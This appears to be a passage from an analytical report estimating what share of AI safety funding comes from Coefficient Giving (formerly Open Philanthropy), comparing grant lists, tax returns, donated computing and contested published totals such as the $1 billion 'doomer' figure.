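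Nvidia made the largest commitment. In October 2026 it promised $250 million of computing power, by its own valuation, over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, which is more than Manifund expects the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund to give in 2026 and nearly two thirds of the British institute's basic budget for 2026/27.

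However, researchers cannot spend donated computing on rent as they could cash, and Nvidia itself set the value at $50 million a year. If providing the computing costs Nvidia half as much, it is giving up only $25 million a year. The donation is worth the full $50 million to a university group that would otherwise have bought the same computing at full price, but much less to a group that had no plans to run large experiments. Cash grants do not raise this problem, which is a reason to list donated computing separately.

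OpenAI and Anthropic have promised even more credits, up to £200 million, to a new British biosecurity laboratory. HM Treasury says the laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats. The credits do not belong in AI safety totals because the laboratory is mainly a biosecurity project, even though AI might create some of those threats.

Joint programmes can make it hard to tell who is paying. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, Google's charitable arm and the nonprofit Cooperative AI Foundation together offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. The same grant could therefore appear as philanthropy, public money and company spending.

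### Choosing a denominator

The external share is a suitable measure for questions about independent work. A nonprofit that tests or criticises AI companies cannot draw on what those companies spend on their internal teams, and it may not want their grants. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding such groups, Anthropic's spending on its own researchers would do little to keep them running.

Even the external share can overstate an organisation's funding options. NSF's 2023 programme was open only to American universities and nonprofit research organisations, and AI Forge is for American universities, so a European policy group could apply to neither. For that group, the 69% philanthropic share is a better guide to how much of the available funding comes from Coefficient Giving than the 63% share, which includes government research money.

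Whether to count the running costs of state institutes is less clear. They are irrelevant to someone looking for a grant, but anyone asking who pays for outside scrutiny of AI should include them, because a government institute is one of the few bodies that can test advanced models without depending on a company's payroll or a philanthropist's approval. Including them favours the 55% figure for 2025. Such an institute still needs companies to give it access to their models, which limits its independence.

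There is a good case for using the total share to measure who pays for safety work as a whole. Some of the field's best-known technical research came from companies, including Anthropic's work on interpretability and Google DeepMind's on models that learn the wrong goals. Leaving this work out would exaggerate one philanthropic funder's influence on the research agenda. Companies, governments and nonprofits also compete for the same people. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became the British institute's chief scientist, and then left to lead Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds.

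The case against counting companies' own spending is that their research serves them as well as the public. Much of it makes products more reliable, and companies would have paid for some of it even if they weren't worried about catastrophe. A company can also keep its results secret or close a team that causes trouble. A dollar of its safety budget may therefore buy less public benefit than a dollar given to an independent group, although some company research requires access to the most advanced models and can't be done elsewhere.

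High company salaries also distort the total, as they did in the Centre for Effective Altruism's early estimates. If work costs $300,000 per person per year outside companies and $1 million inside them, Coefficient Giving's money would pay for 48% of the people working on AI safety in 2025, compared with 37% of the spending. Neither figure is precise, but the gap shows how much of the drop from the external share to the total share comes from companies' higher costs.

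The external share is the better measure of how much the field relies on one donor, and the version that counts only outside research money is closest to what most grantees face.

| Year and measure | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving ($m) | All funding counted ($m) | Share | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 external, NSF and academia only | 46 | 91 | 50% | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
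| 2023 external, with the UK taskforce's safety work | 46 | 116 | 40% | As above, with AI Safety Institute and AI Security Institute |
| 2023 external, with the taskforce's full £100 million | 46 | 216 | 21% | As above, with UK government |
| 2023 total, without the taskforce | 46 | 123 | 37% | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2023 total, with the taskforce's safety work | 46 | 148 | 31% | As above, with AI Safety Institute and AI Security Institute |
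| 2025 external, outside work only | 351 | 557 | 63% | Coefficient Giving; Manifund; AI Security Institute; programme budgets |
| 2025 external, with state institutes' running costs | 351 | 640 | 55% | As above, with DSIT |
| 2025 total, 300 company researchers | 351 | 940 | 37% | As above, with assumed company spending |
| 2025 total, with $300 million of computing | 351 | 1,240 | 28% | As above |

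## What the grant records miss, and why published totals disagree

In autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving's public grants lists omitted its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution. They also omitted a grant of more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, according to Manifund. The three grants total at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants that Coefficient Giving's AI fund listed for 2026.

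Omissions like these make Coefficient Giving's share look too low, while gaps in other funders' records make it look too high. The gaps in other funders' records are harder to find because few of them publish as much.

### Late and missing grants

By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's AI and catastrophic-risk funds together listed $287 million for 2026, but the organisation had committed $352 million in August alone, so at least $65 million was missing. The real gap was probably far larger, since the organisation expected to pass $1 billion by the end of the year.

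Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is 54% based on its own forecast. Using the $287 million from the lists instead, alongside the $852 million expected from other donors, would give a share of 25%, but that unfairly compares one funder's published grants with everyone else's plans.

Coefficient Giving typically takes up to a few months to list a grant and sometimes waits for the grantee to announce it. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* asks grantees not to discuss a grant publicly until the money has arrived. Many of August's grants could have been missing in October for these reasons. Resolution's absence is harder to explain, because its grant had been public since July. The lists also grew slowly in the two weeks to 15 October, when the AI fund's count for 2026 did not change and the catastrophic-risk fund's list gained one grant, worth about $1.2 million.

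Coefficient Giving may never publish some of its grants. It promises in its publishing policy to publish the "vast majority" of them, and in its FAQ to share basic information about all of them by default. In its privacy policy, it promises to publish only "many", with exceptions for grantees whom publicity could endanger, for instance in sensitive political or legal environments. If those exceptions are mostly for policy work, the published lists are less reliable for AI governance funding than for technical research funding.

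The entries have also become less informative. Until mid-2025, the organisation wrote a page for most grants that briefly summarised the grantee's work. Without those pages, it is harder for outsiders to judge whether a grant counts as AI safety.

Databases that copy the lists can fall further behind. A user of the *EA Grants Database*, an independent website, found that it listed no Coefficient Giving grants dated after September, although the funder's own farm animal welfare list had newer ones. The website's developer then fixed the problem.

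Late listing of grants affects counts of recent years most, as with McAleese's count for 2024. The error shrinks as the missing grants are added, so a count of 2019 made today should hardly be affected.

### Grants that change year or category

The catastrophic-risk fund's 2025 total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks, but this only lowered Coefficient Giving's 2025 share, calculated from both funds' lists, from 73% to 72%. If somebody moved the missing $12 million to another year, it still counts in any total covering both years, but if it was moved to another cause, it no longer counts in any year.

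Differences between a funder's records and a grantee's can be much larger. Coefficient Giving counts its three-year renewal for Epoch AI as $68 million. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about a third of that and presumably the first year's money. Both records can be right, but they differ by $45 million for 2026. A database that uses both funders' and grantees' records must link the two entries as one grant, or it will count a third of the money twice.

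### Funders that publish less

Even relatively open funders have incomplete records. The LTFF's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million over the fund's lifetime, while the payout chart of its parent organisation, EA Funds, shows 823 worth $35.5 million. The database omits about 14% of the money, although the two sources agree exactly for 2025. For 2026, seven back-dated grants raised the database's total from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks, while the chart showed $1.52 million.

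Longview Philanthropy is much harder to check because it mainly advises wealthy donors, who then make the grants themselves. It publishes only one figure for an individual fund, which is the 18 organisations its Frontier AI Fund supported in its first nine months. It gives no grant amounts, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the $60 million it directed to AI safety in 2025 also appears in another donor's records.

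Manifund's table leaves out Halcyon Futures, which starts new organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Halcyon says it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which later raised $500 million, but it doesn't publish its own giving. The $500 million is mostly useless for calculating shares because it includes other funders' grants and probably investments.

AISTOF is an example of how weak an estimate can be. Manifund estimates in its database that AISTOF has given $47 million in total, but can itemise only 9% of that, or about $4 million. A similar amount, $4.5 million, passed through Manifund's own platform in 2025 and 2026. AISTOF says it has raised more than $30 million. It cannot have given away more than it raised, so either that figure is out of date or the $47 million is too high, perhaps by as much as $17 million.

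Gifts from anonymous donors may leave no record. An anonymous donor gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $15.6 million in 2021, but nobody knows how many similar gifts went unannounced. Each missing gift makes Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding look larger than it is.

### What Trace can add

Manifund's *Trace* combines many of these records. At its launch in August 2026, it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants, 700 funders and 1,800 recipients, according to *Announcing Trace*. Automated programs regularly collect most of the data from public sources, and users can submit corrections. Where a funder has published no figure, Manifund enters a rough estimate and marks it as one, because it considers guesses "more helpful than nothing".

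By 1 November the total had grown 25% in under three months, to $3.5 billion, while the number of grants had risen by only about 9%. The new entries must have been unusually large, or Manifund revised some old ones upwards. A share calculated from Trace in August could therefore be quite different from one calculated in November, even for the same years.

Anyone calculating Coefficient Giving's share from Trace would have to choose a definition of AI safety, remove regranted money, and exclude the animal welfare grants, which Trace includes because it copies Coefficient Giving's and EA Funds' complete lists. The hardest decision would be whether to keep the estimates.

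The 2025 figures show how much that decision can matter. Coefficient Giving's AI fund lists $324 million of grants. Five other funders have published lists of their grants or projects: SFF ($35 million), Schmidt Sciences ($10 million), the Future of Life Institute ($7 million), Manifund ($6 million) and the LTFF ($1 million). Coefficient Giving's share is about 85% among these six funders, and about 66% after adding the less documented money from Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF.

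Leaving out estimates favours whichever funder has the most complete public records. Longview publishes no list of its giving, but $60 million is a much better guess than zero. For calculating the share, keeping Trace's estimates is better than dropping them, as long as their uncertainty is shown.

### What tax returns can check

American foundations must file public tax returns listing the grants they have paid. These returns are a check on the grants databases because they list grants whether or not the funder chose to publish them on its website.

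Good Ventures' tax returns cover only part of the money, since affiliated entities and donor-advised funds pay for some of the grants. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which collects the returns, lists charitable disbursements of $338 million for the year to June 2023 and $377 million for the year to June 2024. If the foundation spent evenly through each year, it disbursed about $358 million in calendar 2023. Good Ventures puts the grants Open Philanthropy recommended that year at $575 million. The returns would then account for only about 62% of the money, and the affiliated entities and donor-advised funds presumably paid the rest.

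The charities that hold the donor-advised funds file returns too, but these need not show which donor's account paid for each gift.

The returns also appear late. The latest one ProPublica shows ends in June 2024, so it doesn't cover the growth of 2025 and 2026. The totals also include all causes, not just AI safety. *Development Co‑operation Profiles*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts $203.4 million of Good Ventures' giving in 2024 as aid to poorer countries. That is more than half of what the foundation disbursed in the year to June 2024, though the periods only partly overlap.

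Still, the returns show how much commitments and disbursements can differ. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 records $369.4 million of grants in the accounts, 15% more than the $320.9 million paid in cash. Over the same year, the amount the foundation owed grantees rose from $141 million to $188 million.

Good Ventures' tax returns can also help confirm that a large grant existed. The foundation's liabilities rose by $38 million in the year to June 2019, when Open Philanthropy made its five-year, $55 million grant to CSET. If Good Ventures had paid a fifth of that grant by June, it still owed $44 million, roughly enough to explain the increase. But the return can't be used to determine whether the grant belongs in 2018 or 2019, because it covers July 2018 to June 2019.

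The lists of recipients are more useful. *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary by GrantExec, which sells grant data, shows $17.89 million for CSET, $11.84 million for the Horizon Institute for Public Service and $10.50 million for the RAND Corporation. Horizon places technology specialists in government, and RAND is a large policy research organisation. GrantExec labels the filing 2024, but the total assets match those at the end of June 2023. The summary also wrongly places Georgetown University in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so its details need checking against the original return.

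These payments are large compared with McAleese's figure for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023, which was $46 million. If he left out the $22.3 million for Horizon and RAND, and if all of it was for AI governance and promised in 2023, Open Philanthropy's share that year was 67%, not 57%. The return doesn't show whether all the money was for AI governance or when it was promised. It describes both payments only as "General Support", RAND works on many other subjects, and half of the accounting year falls in 2022. Still, the return makes it more plausible that his totals missed some governance funding.

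Grantees that are public charities must disclose their total contributions in their returns but can withhold their donors' names. Comparing that total with a funder's grants list can show roughly how much one organisation depends on one funder. Building a total for the field would take hundreds of such comparisons and would still leave out university laboratories, foreign organisations and individuals.

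### The $1 billion total

The size of the field's funding has become an issue in debates over American AI policy. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned about catastrophic AI risk. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and called Open Philanthropy the largest donor "by far".

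Much of that total comes from one gift, Buterin's $665 million to the Future of Life Institute. In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left it out. Adding it raised them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and the gift made up between 43% and 57% of these new totals. The institute's grants in 2025 came to about 1% of the gift, so it is misleading to treat the whole amount as money already spent on AI safety work.

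Including Buterin's gift also lowers Open Philanthropy's share of the total. As a hypothetical example, if Open Philanthropy had supplied $400 million of the $500 million, adding the gift would reduce its share from 80% to 34%. The yearly figures for 2015 to 2024 put Open Philanthropy's AI safety commitments at about $500 million, which is less than the value of Buterin's gift. A total that includes the whole gift can support the claim that the field had received over $1 billion, but it is much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

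Sacks went further, arguing that this "propaganda money" had changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The poll doesn't show what caused the difference. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction risks the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors' money has not determined what the public fears.

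Weiss-Blatt has a stronger case when she calls the field "top down", because its funding is unusually concentrated, with around two thirds of its philanthropic money coming from one funder. Adelstein is also right that the field contains hundreds of separate groups, which may disagree with one another even when the same donor funds them.

Open Philanthropy did not dispute the $1 billion figure in its reply to Fortune. A spokesperson said that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The organisation described the work it funded on those risks as nonpartisan.

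### Larger totals in 2026

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map that credits Coefficient Giving with $2.034 billion out of $2.879 billion, or 71%. The figures combine past grants, transfers between organisations and projected commitments for 2026.

Coefficient Giving's yearly AI safety commitments from 2015 to 2025 total about $850 million. Adding the $1 billion it expected to commit in 2026 gives $1.85 billion, about $184 million less than Weiss-Blatt's figure. Counting transfers twice or including more grants from the catastrophic-risk fund could explain the difference. Up to about $650 million of the $1.85 billion was still a forecast in September, so a total like hers mixes money organisations have received with money they may receive later.

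Her figure for all other donors is harder to accept. Subtracting Coefficient Giving's $2.034 billion from her total leaves them $845 million over the field's whole history. Manifund expects them to give slightly more than that in 2026 alone, and they had already given between $310 million and $510 million by the end of 2025. If the map also includes Buterin's whole gift, as her earlier totals did, only $180 million is left for the rest, which is less than they gave in 2024 and 2025.

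If other donors' 2026 plans were counted as Coefficient Giving's are, those donors' total would be between $1.16 billion and $1.36 billion. Coefficient Giving's share would then be 60% to 64%, using Weiss-Blatt's own figure for its funding. Excluding all 2026 money, the yearly figures give a share of 63% to 73%. Her 71% falls within the second range, but she reached it by including a forecast for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, and apparently leaving out most of the other funders' plans.

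A much larger figure soon came from the Bull Moose Project, an American political group. It claimed in a report that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about the report. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, told the Post that the network was promoting "AI doomerism" without regard for the consequences.

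The $5.9 billion cannot be a total for AI safety as defined here. Philanthropists gave about $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion to AI safety from 2015 to 2025, and adding everything expected in 2026 brings the total to only about $3 billion to $3.2 billion. The report also counts more than $611 million of political donations, which may have had nothing to do with AI. Coefficient Giving had given away $7 billion across all its causes by September 2026, so a count that included malaria and animal welfare could easily reach $5.9 billion. Treating the whole sum as AI safety funding would greatly overstate the field's size and make Coefficient Giving's share look very low.

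### How much hidden giving would change the answer

Coefficient Giving's 2025 share would fall to one half only if unrecorded donors gave $194 million, more than all the other donors in Manifund's table combined. The records would then be missing 55% of what other donors gave. If they were missing only 14%, as the LTFF's lifetime database is, Coefficient Giving's share would still be 66%.

The result depends on how one measures Coefficient Giving's own money. The last row below is calculated as if every grant lasted two years, so the 2025 figure is half of 2025's commitments plus half of 2024's. The last column adds $37 million to the known donors' total to account for the Future of Life Institute and the Astralis Foundation.

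| Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving | Hidden giving needed if known donors gave $157m | Hidden giving needed if known donors gave $194m |
|---|---|---|
| $409m, both funds' lists | $252m | $215m |
| $351m, its own statement | $194m | $157m |
| $324m, the AI fund's list | $167m | $130m |
| $260m, grants spread over two years | $103m | $66m |

When commitments are counted in full, as is usual, a single overlooked donor no larger than the known ones would not be enough. Longview, the largest of the other donors in 2025, directed about $60 million, and even the lowest figure in the first three rows is more than twice that. In the last row, one more donor of Longview's size would almost be enough. But that row is a little unfair to Coefficient Giving, because it spreads only that funder's grants over several years and leaves everyone else's in the year they made them.

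Any unreported grants by Coefficient Giving would raise its share. For each extra dollar it gave, other funders would need to have given another unreported dollar to bring that share down to one half. Its $351 million total may already include grants missing from its lists, but if the total excludes governance grants, as a literal reading suggests, other funders' unreported giving would have to be even larger.

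The best evidence for large hidden gifts is Open Philanthropy's comparison of AI safety with climate philanthropy, which implied at least $450 million of giving to AI safety and security in 2024. The known funders gave at most $252 million that year. If the missing $198 million was real and other donors gave the same amount in 2025, Coefficient Giving's 2025 share was just under 50%, or 47% with the Future of Life Institute and Astralis included. Some of those donors may already be in the 2025 table, which would make the share higher. Nobody has published a list of gifts that would fill the gap, so a 2025 share below one half is possible but unlikely.
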